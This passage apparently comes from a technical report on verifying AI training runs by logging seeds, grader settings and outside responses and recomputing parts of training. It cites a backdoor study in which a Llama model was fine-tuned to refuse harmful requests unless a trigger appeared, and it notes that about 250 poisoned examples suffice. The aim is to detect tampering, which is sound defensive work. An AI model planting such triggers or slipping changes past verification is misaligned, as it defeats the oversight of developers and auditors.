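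- **The attempts.** A model writes one token at a time, but it can calculate the probabilities for a finished text in a single pass. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the software picks "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7. If the logged seed gives 0.55, the next word must be "yes", and a log that shows "no" is false.
- **The scores.** If the grader is a program, such as a set of tests for computer code, the developer can run it again. If the grader is another model, the log must include its weights and settings.
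- **Responses from outside.** A model may search the web or use other software while it works, and the same search may give a different answer a month later. The verifier has to use the recorded responses, so a separate machine should hash them as they arrive.

The check on the attempts is exact only if text generation is also deterministic. Otherwise, a rounding difference could change the choice when the random number falls very close to 0.7. The log must also record which version of the weights produced each attempt, because generation and updating often run on different machines, and the generating machines may use slightly older weights.

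Checking an attempt could take less chip time than producing it. Denain and Wu assume that chips run less efficiently in reinforcement learning because so much of the work is generating text. A verifier can instead process the finished text all at once. None of the systems in the comparison table has demonstrated this saving on a real reinforcement-learning run.

### Repeating the short late stages in full

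Many models also go through stages of ordinary fine-tuning, which can be short. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. As in their other tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. With 32 examples in a batch, 250 poisoned examples would fill only eight training steps.

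Recomputing 1 per cent of such a stage would probably miss those eight steps. But the largest of these datasets takes only about 3,100 steps on small batches, so a developer could repeat the whole stage. If a late stage uses 1 per cent of a training run's computation, repeating all of it takes as much computation as recomputing a random 1 per cent of the run. Repeating the stage would also detect any undeclared change in it, and this is the stage where later training is least likely to weaken a backdoor.

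A developer could therefore repeat the short late stages and the final conversion in full, always recompute the end of the first stage, and sample the rest. A long reinforcement-learning stage would be harder to fit into this plan. If it used half the computation in a run, repeating it would take half as much computation as a second run, and the developer would again have to choose between repeating it in full and sampling it.
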